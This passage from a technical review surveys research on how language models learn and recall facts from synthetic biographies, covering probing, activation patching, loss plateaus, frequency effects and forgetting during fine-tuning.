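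The design of bioS gives some of the same protection. As with the held-out questions, the attributes are random, so a correct prediction about a new person must draw on the pretrained model. Comparing corpora provides another check. The same kind of probe succeeds on a model trained with five shuffled wordings of each biography and fails on one trained with a single biography per person. If the probe's own training fully explained its success, it would succeed on both models.

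The probe could still be inferring some attributes itself. In the model trained on one biography per person, it already predicts the company city with 69.1% accuracy just before the employer. At that position, the hidden state contains the name of the employer the model is about to write. The probe has thousands of training examples from which to learn that Microsoft is in Redmond, so it could infer the city from the employer even if the model had not yet done so. The trainable embeddings also change how a name enters the model, which may cause the frozen layers to retrieve something they would not normally retrieve there.

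Low probe scores are also ambiguous. According to a summary of earlier work in *Excess Separability* (2026), they show only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point. The model might still store Kestrel's employer with her name but retrieve it only after a cue such as "was employed by". Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a birth date could become more readable after a phrase like "was born on".

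They also let the position probes make small changes to the attention matrices, but accuracy did not rise significantly. More importantly, the model still could not retrieve the facts when a question provided a cue and full fine-tuning could change every parameter. It is therefore unlikely that the linear probes missed a usable link from name to employer.

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes only read the hidden states, so they don't prove that the model uses the information they find. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) notes that what researchers can decode from a model and what affects its output often differ. A direct test of use has to change the activations. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes removing the hidden-state directions that a probe relies on and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random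 directions.

### Changing the activations in models with contradictory facts

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, intervened on models trained on invented biographies. They continued training four existing language models on biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. When a prompt stops just before the university's name, the model could complete it with either one.

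The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Suppose the model answers "Ohfgrgr" for Cavalli. The researchers run it on someone else whose only biography names Ukopnwm, copy the activations from one part of the network into the Cavalli run, and check whether the answer switches. In another version, the activations come from a second model trained without the contradictory biographies.

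They first patched whole attention layers, then individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each compute a weighted sum over the text. For the second test, they chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted to change. The table shows how often patching from another person's run switched the answer.

| Model | Best single attention layer | 30 selected heads |
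|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.6% | 95.9% |
| OPT 2.7B | 64.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.6% | 98.4% |

In every model, the most effective layer was one of the last five. Contradictory facts also affected confidence late in the network. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the models trained with and without them became more certain at the same rate until layer 40, after which the model trained with them became less certain. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate sets of components retrieve the two universities, and that the model outputs the one with the stronger signal.

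The effect was weaker for contradictions about real subjects. Using activations from the model without contradictions at the best single layer switched 14% to 43% of answers, compared with 21% to 67% for the invented people. Real facts may appear many times in a model's original training data, in forms that the researchers cannot control.

This is causal evidence, but it concerns a different step from the one Allen-Zhu and Li investigated. Pham and colleagues changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They can therefore show which late components determine the choice between two universities, but not whether the model used Cavalli's name to retrieve those universities. Their example prompt also includes his birth date and birthplace, which the model could use as clues, as it might in bioS. They also patched only attention, so the feed-forward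 networks remain largely unexamined.

Testing the role of the name itself requires disturbing the name, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does in four models, some of which fill in hidden text. The procedure adds noise to the tokens that name the subject of a fact, then restores one internal activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The activations that mattered most were at the last token of the subject's name in the early to middle layers and at the position of the answer in the upper layers. The upper-layer result fits the findings of Pham and colleagues.

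The same procedure could test the explanation for bioS directly. If a model trained on single biographies predicts Kestrel's employer from the preceding facts, adding noise to her birth date and university should disrupt the prediction more than adding noise to her name. In a model trained on five shuffled wordings, adding noise to her name should disrupt it more.

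## When only some people are described in several ways

In the corpora that Allen-Zhu and Li used to test knowledge augmentation, everyone had the same number of biographies. In real text, thousands of articles mention a head of state, while a retired schoolteacher may appear on a single web page. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore built a corpus in which half the people have several varied biographies and the other half have only one, and tested the model on the second half. They call the first group the celebrities and the second the minority, although the groups are the same size.

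### Better answers from unchanged biographies

In the bioS version, the minority are 100,000 people with one biography each, whose six sentences were shuffled once. The celebrities are another 100,000 people with five biographies each, and every biography has newly chosen wording and a random sentence order. No celebrity shares a full name with anyone in the minority. A model trained only on the minority's biographies answered just 4.4% of questions about held-out people correctly.

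The model trained on all 600,000 biographies and then on questions about the celebrities. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested it on questions about the minority, it answered 86.8% correctly. With bioR, where Llama wrote one biography for each minority person and five for each celebrity, accuracy on the minority also rose, from 10.0% to 76.3%.

The minority's own biographies were the same with and without the celebrities, and fine-tuning included no questions about the minority. When everyone in bioS had five shuffled biographies, accuracy was 96.6%. Adding the celebrities therefore improved accuracy on the minority by about nine-tenths as much as rewriting their own biographies would have.

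They probably got it with much less training on each biography. If the model trained for the usual 80,000 steps, it went through the larger corpus about 90 times, compared with 540 times for the minority's biographies alone. (The paper's appendix says that celebrity biographies come up one time in six. That looks like a slip, because five biographies per celebrity and one per minority person would make one in six the minority's share. Even if the appendix is right, the minority's biographies came up less often than before.)

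The gain must come from pretraining, because the choice of fine-tuning questions does not explain it either. Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the minority, tested it on the other half, and found negligible differences.

The probes support this. When the corpus includes celebrities, the minority's attributes can be read earlier in the biography, and a classifier that sees only the person's name predicts those attributes better. The model seems to have stored the minority's facts with their names, as it does for people with varied biographies.

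This is surprising because nothing in the minority's biographies requires the model to do so. If Marian Kestrel is in the minority, the facts that come before her employer still predict it just as reliably, and a model that used them would reach the same low loss.

### When the celebrities help less

Allen-Zhu and Li varied both the minority's biographies and the text they added. The paper describes some of the results only in words, so some rows of the table have no numbers.

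| Minority biographies | Text added to pretraining | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| bioS, shuffled once | None | 4.4% |
| bioS, shuffled once | Shuffled celebrities | 86.8% |
| bioS, standard order | Shuffled celebrities | Smaller gain |
| bioS, shuffled once, full name in every sentence | Shuffled celebrities, full name once | Smaller gain |
| bioR | None | 10.0% |
| bioR | Celebrities | 76.3% |
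| bioR, full name in every sentence | Celebrities, full name in every sentence | 82.2% |
| bioR, with or without repeated names | Wikipedia and books | Still poor |

Celebrity biographies help most when they resemble the minority's. The gain shrinks when the minority's sentences keep the standard order and the celebrities' do not, possibly because the model can tell the two groups apart. Only one celebrity biography in 360 opens with birth date, birth city, university and major in that order. When the model reaches the employer in a biography that opens this way, there is about a 99% chance that the person belongs to the minority. The model could then handle these biographies separately and go back to using the earlier facts as clues.

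The difference is even more obvious when minority biographies repeat the full name, because their second sentence then opens with a name and a celebrity's opens with a pronoun. But this result is harder to interpret because repeating the full name improves extraction by itself, so the minority may have started higher and had less room to improve.

For the Wikipedia control, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with 16 gigabytes of English Wikipedia and books, the text BERT was trained on. Half of the training sequences came from this collection and half from the minority's bioR biographies. They report that the model's English improved but that it still answered questions about the minority poorly.

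Too little exposure to the biographies can't be the reason. In the 150,000 steps that Allen-Zhu and Li used for bioR, half of the training text covers the minority's biographies about 510 times. With celebrities in the corpus, the same number of steps covers them only about 170 times.

Wikipedia contains many biographies, and several articles may describe the same famous person. But unlike the celebrity biographies, Wikipedia's don't all cover the same six attributes, and most of its text isn't about people's birthplaces and employers. The model was also trained on very little of Wikipedia more than once, because 16 gigabytes is roughly 4 billion tokens, at about four characters per token, and half of the training run covers 3.7 billion. A small model trained on an article only once may learn few of its facts. The control shows that general English text is not enough, but it doesn't show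 whether the model needed similar biographies, more repetition or both.

### Shared retrieval, frequency or coverage

The best explanation for these results is that the model learns one way of retrieving facts and uses it for everybody. Once it has learned from the varied biographies to retrieve 100,000 celebrities' employers from their names, storing Kestrel's employer in the same form may take only a small change to the parameters. Predicting her employer from her birth date and university would require the model to learn a separate way of retrieving it.

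This would explain why the probes find the minority's attributes at the name, and why the benefit shrinks when the two groups' biographies look different. It would also explain why it doesn't matter which group the fine-tuning questions are about, since the model would retrieve facts about both groups in the same way.

The evidence is still indirect, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not change the activations to test whether the two groups share any components. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence that mixed training leads models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters to represent a fact similarly in a biography and in a question, which two-stage training mostly fails to do.

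The two groups also differ in frequency. If training samples all biographies equally, each celebrity appears five times as often as each minority person, and this imbalance might help by itself. Zucchet and colleagues found a comparable gain just from making some people appear more often than others, for example with power-law frequencies. They never repeated anyone's biography word for word, so the gain could not have come from giving only some people varied text.

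For the same reason, their result does not show that frequency can make a memorized fact extractable. A model that is never trained on the same biography twice has no fixed text to memorize, so it was unlikely to fail the way Allen-Zhu and Li's model did. That model had also already memorized its single biographies, so learning them faster would not have helped.

Frequency could still matter by determining what the model learns first. If the model learns the celebrities' facts early because it sees them more often, it will already be able to retrieve facts by name when it starts to memorize the minority's facts. Both explanations would then be partly right.

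A further experiment could separate the effects of frequency and variety by giving each celebrity a single fixed biography and showing it five times as often as each minority biography. If frequency is enough, the minority's accuracy should still rise. The reverse test would keep the celebrities' five varied biographies but show each celebrity only as often as each minority person. Allen-Zhu and Li report neither test. If the one-in-six figure in their appendix were correct, each celebrity would have appeared less often than each minority person. Their experiment would then in effect have been a version of the second test, and frequency could not explain the minority's gain.

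Xu and Chen (2025) suggest another possibility in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, a theoretical analysis of a simplified model trained on data much like the celebrity corpus. Frequent facts appear with several phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from", while rare facts appear with only one. Fine-tuning uses only questions about frequent facts. They prove that the model can then answer questions about the rare facts too, if fine-tuning covers enough of the phrases.

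In their account, the model stores a fact partly through the phrase that stated it, and fine-tuning has to connect the question format to these phrases. A question about a frequent fact connects the format to several phrases at once. If the language has R phrases, each frequent fact appears with K of them, and fine-tuning uses n questions, their upper bound on the share of wrong answers is R × exp(−nK²/2R²).

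The bioS model had enough coverage of this kind. There are about 50 templates for each attribute, and fine-tuning on half of the people gives 50,000 questions per attribute. Even with one phrase per fact, the bound is 50 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.2%, yet the model trained on single biographies got more than 90% of its answers wrong. The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly for a 12-layer model, but each template appeared in the biographies of about a thousand of the people used in fine-tuning, which should be plenty. A more important difference is that each sentence in Xu and Chen's data states one fact about one subject. A model therefore has no earlier facts to use as clues, so their analysis leaves out the problem that shuffling the sentences solves.

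### Which questions to use for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning results differ for models trained on real text. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of questions. Scores on three benchmarks were 4% to 7% higher after training on the better-known half. Their theory predicts that training on better-known facts works better even when the test questions are about obscure subjects. Xu and Chen found a similar gap when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. The model answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after training on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% after training on places with few.

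Ghosal and colleagues think that training on questions about poorly stored facts teaches the model to ignore the name. If the model can't retrieve someone's occupation, it can still lower its loss by learning to give a common one, such as "actor". It then tends to do the same for people whose occupations it has stored well.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw almost no difference between celebrity and minority questions, possibly because their training was unusual. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when the model trained for longer or when frequencies were more even. In bioS, the model saw each minority person dozens of times, and celebrities were only about five times as common. On the web, many facts appear only a few times, while others appear very often.

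### Obscure people in real text

Allen-Zhu and Li say their bioR result strongly suggests the same effect in real-world data. If they are right, a model trained on only one web page about the retired schoolteacher could still answer questions about that person, because it has learned from better-documented people how to connect facts to names. Developers could then rewrite only some of the pages about obscure people and expect better answers about the others too.

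The Wikipedia control is a reason for caution, because one might expect encyclopedia articles and books to help in the same way as the celebrities' biographies. The results with different sentence orders and names also suggest that the format has to match closely. Staff pages about well-known lecturers might help with a similar page about an obscure lecturer, but news stories about film stars might not. A web corpus may contain enough well-documented people for every common type of page, but these experiments cannot show whether it does, because they used a single format at a time.

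The model also saw the minority's biographies often enough to memorize them, an advantage that many obscure people lack. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, published in 2023, linked a model's accuracy on factual questions to the number of relevant documents in its training data. It estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents. This does not rule out a celebrity effect, since a fact that appears in one document may never have been stored, and better retrieval can't help with facts that aren't stored. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, published in 2025, also found that a model memorizes almost none of the biographies of invented people when these make up too small a share of its web text.

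Developers who rewrite only some real web pages have not been able to rely on the model learning facts from the other pages better too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an early continued pretraining run for which the developers had rewritten only some of their factual web pages. The rewritten text made up about 5% to 10% of the tokens. When they moved to longer runs on a much larger corpus, the expected gains on factual questions did not appear, and some scores were lower than after the shorter runs. The developers connect this to how often individual facts appeared in the larger mixture, and they responded by extending the rewriting to the broader collection of factual pages. They credit the final model's gains on factual questions mainly to the rewriting and to finding more of the relevant pages, but they did not test for a celebrity effect, and the larger corpus changed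 many things at once.

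## The plateau before a model learns anyone's facts

The experiments described so far tested models after training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues tested a model at many points during training. The model soon learned which cities, universities and employers occur in the biographies. Its score then stayed flat for thousands of steps before it learned anything about individual people. The plateau's length depends on how many people there are and how often each one appears.

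### A new biography every time

Their standard model is a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It trains on the biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. If each sequence is one biography, the model sees each person about 32 times.

Each person has six attributes. Five are the same as in bioS, and the sixth is the city where the person lives. The program draws this city independently, whereas in bioS the employer determines the company city.

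Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the program uses 20 of them in training and holds back 5 for testing. The split differs from person to person, so the model still trains on every template in someone's biography. Each time a person appears in training, the program picks new templates and shuffles the six sentences, all of which contain the person's full name. This allows about 46 billion different biographies per person, so the model almost never trains on the same text twice.

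The researchers measure the attribute loss on biographies written with the held-back templates, because testing with questions would mean fine-tuning a copy of the model at every measurement point, which would be slow. A sentence that begins "Marian Tobias Kestrel is a native of" specifies the person and the kind of fact, as a question would. If the model has never seen that wording with her name, it can't complete the sentence by reciting one from its training data.

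This shortcut would have been badly misleading for the first bioS model, which could complete almost any biography but answer few questions. It is safer here because the wording and order keep changing, and under similar conditions Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered nearly every question. It is still a proxy, because most sentences in a test biography follow other facts about the same person, while a question is asked without those facts.

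### The score of a model that knows nobody

The attribute loss can fall a long way before the model has learned any facts about individuals. For example, the loss drops once the model learns that a city follows "is a native of", even though it still hasn't learned where Kestrel was born.

This kind of learning can lower the loss only to the no-knowledge baseline. The calculation is the same as for bioS, but the baseline is higher because this corpus has more cities and employers.

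| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 9.64 |
| University | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 500 | 8.97 |
| Home city | 800 | 9.64 |
| **Total per person** | | **58.6** |

The first row assumes the same range of birth dates as bioS. With natural logarithms, the total is 40.6, or about 6.8 per attribute. A model at this level guessing each attribute's value would be right about 0.3% of the time, averaged over the six attributes.

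### Three phases of learning

In the very short first phase, the model learns the overall distribution of each attribute's values, and the loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline. In the second phase, the loss stays at that baseline and accuracy stays close to zero. In the third, the model gradually learns which values belong to which people, and the loss falls and accuracy rises.

The plateau gets longer as the population grows. Zucchet and colleagues fitted a curve to the step at which it ends:

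> end of plateau = 0.43 × N^0.81

N is the number of people. The formula gives a plateau of about 1,100 steps for 16,000 people, 3,400 for 64,000 and 5,900 for 128,000. Doubling N makes the plateau about 75% longer.

The three phases also appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, model size and number of people. They even appeared in a recurrent model, which carries a running summary from each token to the next instead of using attention over earlier tokens.

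A second group has since found the plateau with a different corpus and model. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a model with the Pythia-160M architecture on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with five attributes. The plateau appeared whether each person had one biography, five, or a number that varied around five.

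The proposed explanation for the plateau is that the model sees template tokens far more often than any one person's name. In the version with five biographies per person, each attribute has 100 templates, and each template appears in about 5,000 sentences per pass through the corpus. A given person's full name appears in only five biographies. The model therefore learns what usually follows a template long before it learns what follows a name. In the simplified mathematical model, attention to a token also grows with how much the model has already learned from it, which favors the templates further.

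To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers during the plateau with its answers at the end of training. Answers to the same template were more alike during the plateau, as one would expect if they depended little on the name. Similarly, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a simplified one-layer model passes through a stage in which its answers depend only on the type of fact.

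### How a trained model looks up a fact

Ignoring the name is costly because a trained transformer depends on it to find the fact. Earlier research on language models suggests that recall takes three steps:

1. The first attention layer gathers the pieces of the name. "Marian", "Tobias" and "Kestrel" come together in the hidden state at the last name token.
2. The feed-forward networks in the next layers use this combined name to look up what the model has stored about the person. They add it to the hidden state at the same position.
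3. When the text reaches a phrase such as "was employed by", a late attention layer selects the employer from the information at the name and carries it to the current position. The model can then predict "Microsoft".

Allen-Zhu and Li's probing results are consistent with the second step. In models trained on varied biographies, they could use probes to recover a person's attributes from the hidden state next to the name.

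When the model predicts the wrong employer, training works backwards from the error to decide which parameters to change, and the same attention connections determine how much of the correction reaches each earlier token. If the model already attends to the name when it predicts the employer, the correction goes to the parameters that process the name, where the fact should be stored. If attention is spread over the whole biography, most of it goes to words unrelated to Kestrel. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this is why learning stalls until the third step is in place.

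### Training with borrowed attention

If they are right, a new model should learn faster when it is given good attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the start. To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it at points from before training to step 16,000. They then trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. The new model still had to learn everything else, including the facts.

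The new model had no plateau when it used the reference model's attention patterns from after that model's own plateau. Later patterns generally worked better than earlier ones, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. The reference model's attention was therefore improving while its loss stayed flat.

The exceptions were the attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which were much worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model has just learned the distribution of values for each attribute. To do this, it has shifted its attention away from the name and toward the words that indicate the attribute, such as "is a native of". An untrained model spreads its attention more evenly, so the name gets a larger share. A new model that has to use the early patterns must therefore learn about Kestrel while barely using her name.

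The researchers also measured attention directly, just before the model predicts the first token of an attribute. The share of attention on the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau, which matches the results of the replacement experiment.

These results leave some doubt about the exact circuit. As Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge, the replacement experiment shows that useful attention patterns form during the plateau, but not that they are the ones in the three-step account. The first step of that account also appeared much earlier than the third, within a few hundred training steps. The researchers suggest that this may be peculiar to their corpus, where each person has a different set of 20 training templates, so gathering the name helps the model predict which template comes next.

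Attention weights also show only roughly how information flows. Earlier layers may have already copied information about Kestrel into the hidden state at "native", so attention to that word in the upper layers could still carry her birthplace. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the attention and measures the effect on learning.

The recurrent model also has a plateau but has no attention patterns to learn, so the formation of attention circuits cannot explain every case. A broader explanation would still fit, which is that any model has to learn to carry information from the name to the place where it predicts the attribute, and learns individual facts slowly until it can.

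### Too few sightings or a stalled model

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The first is that the model has too little evidence. A single biography of Kestrel doesn't show whether Durham is a fact about her or a random city in that text, so the model must be trained on text about her several times before it can learn that the city never changes. The second is that the model has enough evidence, but its parameters are in a flat region of the loss, known as a saddle point, where each training step makes little progress.

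The plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people, which they take as support for the statistical explanation. With twice as many people, each person appears half as often, so it takes about twice as many training steps for everyone to appear the same number of times.

The fit is not exact, however. If the plateau ended after each person had appeared a fixed number of times, the exponent in the formula would be 1 instead of 0.81. Assuming again one biography per sequence, the average person has appeared about 8.7 times by the end of the plateau in a population of 16,000, but 5.9 times in a population of 128,000.

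These numbers also seem high if the model only lacks evidence. With 64,000 people, the model has trained on an average of one biography per person after 500 steps. Because the program picks people at random, about 26% of them have appeared at least twice by then, always with the same facts. An ideal learner could infer from those 17,000 people that attributes belong to names. The transformer takes another 2,900 steps, which suggests it is slow to use the evidence it has.

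The replacement experiment is also evidence against the statistical explanation, since the new model has no plateau even though it sees each person no more often. But it does not rule that explanation out. The borrowed attention comes from a model that has already seen everyone repeatedly, so the new model effectively starts with the information that the name matters. The first model may have needed repeated sightings to learn this.

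A plateau can also appear when nothing in the data repeats. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic and other simple tasks, drawing new examples at every step. In their main task, the model reads 16 random numbers and has to copy the first one, then add each neighboring pair, with sums that start again from 0 after 16. There are about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so the model almost never sees the same one twice.

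The loss on this task also stays flat, then falls suddenly. During the plateau, the model copies the first number correctly but gets the sums wrong, often by repeating the same number. Its hidden states at different output positions become almost identical. Gopalani and Hu also found repetitive output and similar hidden states very early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

Attention again improves before the loss does. When the researchers gave a new model the final attention patterns and held them fixed, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the final feed-forward network or embeddings instead made little difference. Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by 10 during training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

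The arithmetic tasks show that slow learning of attention is enough to cause a plateau, even without a shortage of examples. Accuracy on these tasks then jumps, because once the model has learned to attend to the right pair of numbers, it needs only one rule to add them. On the biographies, accuracy climbs gradually because the model still has 384,000 separate facts to store after it has learned to attend to names.

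Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an answer based on a very small model. It receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn to attend to the last vector and to apply the right weights to it.

At first, neither the attention nor the weights can improve much without the other. The model attends equally to all T vectors, so only 1/T of the useful signal reaches the weights. Until the weights have improved a little, attending to the right vector doesn't improve the output, so training doesn't shift the attention toward it. As the weights slowly improve, the attention starts to shift toward the right vector, which makes the weights improve faster. The loss barely moves for most of this time and then falls quickly.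 In this model, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d.

This result weakens the argument from the plateau's growth, because a plateau that lengthens with the population is compatible with either explanation. Stalled optimization also predicts a longer plateau when there is more to learn, since the plateau grows with d. In a two-layer transformer trained on a similar task, it grew even faster, roughly as d^1.29. However, the theory doesn't predict the exponent of 0.81, because the number of people in a biography corpus is not the same as d.

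The most plausible account is that repeated exposure gives the model evidence that facts depend on names, but the model learns from this evidence slowly because its attention and its stored facts have to improve together.

### Learning some people first

If the model learns one way of retrieving facts and uses it for everyone, as the celebrity experiment suggests, frequent exposure to a small group of people could be enough to get it past the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making how often people appear follow a power law, with the person at rank r appearing in proportion to 1/r^α. When α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and larger values concentrate the data on the top-ranked people.

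The plateau became much shorter as α increased. But with this imbalance, people at the bottom of the ranking appear less often, so the model learns their facts more slowly.

The best exponents α were between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the top tenth of the ranking accounts for almost half of the biographies. The last person still appears about 10 times, compared with an average of 32 per person. With α = 1, that person would appear fewer than three times. More imbalance helps when the population is larger or training is shorter, because the plateau would otherwise take up more of the run.

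The training algorithm may also affect how well a model learns facts about the rare people. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares Muon and Adam on questions about similar invented people whose frequencies follow a power law, and finds that Muon learns the rare facts better. Zucchet and colleagues used a variant of Adam.

Changing the frequencies during training avoids much of the trade-off. In the warm-up schedule, the model first trains on a subset of the people, which shortens the plateau. It then trains on everyone equally, so that it learns each person's facts equally well. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached an attribute accuracy of 94.92%.

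Zucchet and colleagues compare this with a lower figure, 63.26%, from a model trained on only 83,000 people but scored on all 128,000. Because its training left out the other 45,000, even perfect recall would have given it only about 65%. The comparison shows that warm-up is much better than leaving people out to make the task manageable, but it doesn't measure the gain over showing the model everyone equally often from the start.

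The theory in *The emergence of sparse attention* helps explain why a favored group speeds up learning for the others. Suppose that the relevant vector is the same one in a share p of the examples and random in the rest. The model learns the weights for the repeated vector first, which improves its attention, and the better attention helps it learn everything else. The plateau is then roughly proportional to

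> T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about four times shorter than without repetition. The benefit is temporary, since repetition slows learning in the long run. In more realistic models, too much repetition also leads to overfitting, where the model does well on the repeated examples in ways that don't carry over to the others. A warm-up group that is too small carries the same risk, because the model could memorize those few people without learning a method that works for everyone.

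Repetition may also help for reasons unrelated to the content of the repeated examples. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as sparse parity, in which a model reads 20 values of +1 or −1 and must output the product of six of them without being told which six. Small networks trained on 16,384 of the roughly one million possible inputs learned the task in about 1,500 steps. Networks trained on all possible inputs needed more than 2,000 steps, even though each step used every one of those inputs.

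Training first on a small set with random labels produced a similar speedup. Random labels contain no information about the task, so the benefit must come from how this training changes the network's weights. Liu and colleagues show that training on a small dataset changes the relative sizes of the weights in different layers, which lets the network learn useful features faster. In transformers, much of the advantage disappeared when they raised the learning rate or the initial size of the matrices that determine attention.

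This supports the idea that the plateau is partly an optimization problem, although none of their tasks involved storing facts about people. A closer test would be a warm-up on invented people who never appear again. If it shortened the plateau for a new population, the gain could not come from facts learned in advance. In a second warm-up, each person's attributes would change from one biography to the next. This would show whether the model has to learn to use names or only needs better-scaled weights.

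Developers may gain less from such schedules than these experiments suggest. Web text already mentions some people far more often than others. Liu and colleagues also do not expect to see their effect directly in many natural-language corpora, partly because web data contains many near-duplicates.

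## Adding new people to a trained model

In the second half of *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues start with a model already trained on biographies of 64,000 people. It gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. When they trained it further to add new people, its recall of the original people collapsed before it had learned much about the new ones.

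### Confident answers about strangers

The strangers are 16,000 people whose biographies never appeared in training. Their attributes are random, so the best prediction gives every possible value the same probability. This prediction's attribute loss is the no-knowledge baseline, and the model's loss on the strangers roughly equals it during the plateau. Soon after the plateau ends, as the model starts learning facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the strangers rises above the baseline.

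A loss above the baseline means that the model favors some values with no basis for doing so. With 500 employers, equal probabilities give a loss of 8.97 bits. If the model instead gives one employer a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other 499, it will be right about one stranger in 500, and its average loss will be 12.3 bits. In general:

> loss on strangers = no-knowledge baseline + D(even probabilities ‖ the model's probabilities)

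D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are even and grows as they concentrate on a few values.

The model is still less confident about people who weren't in its training data. On average, it gives its most likely token a lower probability for them than for people it was trained on. Confidence could therefore help detect made-up answers, but these averages don't show how well it would work for a single answer.

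The training data may explain the false confidence. By the end of training, each person has appeared about 32 times, so training almost never penalizes the model for treating a name as one it has learned.

### Recall collapses before the new facts arrive

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people, without any text about the original 64,000. The learning rate was about a thirteenth of the peak rate in pretraining. Even so, performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new ones. The model learned the new facts only with longer training. The collapse was worse with more new people.

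A small amount of text is enough to do this damage. At 128 biographies per step, the first 100 steps cover 12,800 biographies, fewer than one per person in the largest run.

The model had spare capacity. The attributes of 64,000 people amount to about 3.8 million bits, while 44 million parameters could hold 88 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. The model also still gave some correct answers about the original people, although its loss on them rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline. This is possible because a few confident errors can raise the average loss a lot.

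Zucchet and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the model starting out confidently wrong about the new people. Correcting this takes many training steps, which damage what the model has stored about everyone else.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new data. In tests with 4,000 new people, each original person appeared between 1/32 as often and twice as often as each new one, depending on the run. Because there were 16 times as many original people, their biographies made up between a third and 97% of the text. Replay helped the model recover and reduced the final damage. According to the paper's main text, it also partly prevented the initial drop, but a figure caption contradicts this.

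Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, training a model on 100,000 invented people and then on 20,000 more. They report that replay preserved a substantial amount of the original knowledge even when the replayed biographies made up only 10% of the data. Replaying one biography of everyone worked better than replaying two biographies of half the people. They also tried penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original facts. This slowed the forgetting, but the model ended up in the same state as it did without the penalty.

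Developers who lack the original data can replay text that the model generates, but this was much less effective. With their best generation method and all parameters trainable, Wang and colleagues found that the model correctly reproduced about 30% of the original people's attributes word for word when generated text made up half of the training text, and 7% when it made up a tenth. Before the new people were added, a model of this kind trained on five biographies per person scored about 81%.

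### Rarely seen people cause no collapse

The result is very different when the model has already seen the people in the fine-tuning data. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. It learned the frequent people almost perfectly but got only about half of the attributes right for the other 120,000, who had each appeared about 11 times. Fine-tuning on those 120,000 raised the model's accuracy on them to nearly 70%. Neither this nor fine-tuning on only the frequent people caused a sudden collapse.

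So neither training on a narrower set of people nor training on facts that the model often gets wrong is enough to cause the collapse. A developer might safely use later training to strengthen facts that the model has half learned, even if adding many new subjects would be harmful.

Fine-tuning only on new people also changes the training data unusually sharply. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues added new facts to a large model's training data and found that the model forgot them gradually. Zucchet and colleagues think forgetting was faster in their experiment because the data changed more.

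Tests on larger models support this. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand reached 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on questions it could already answer, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

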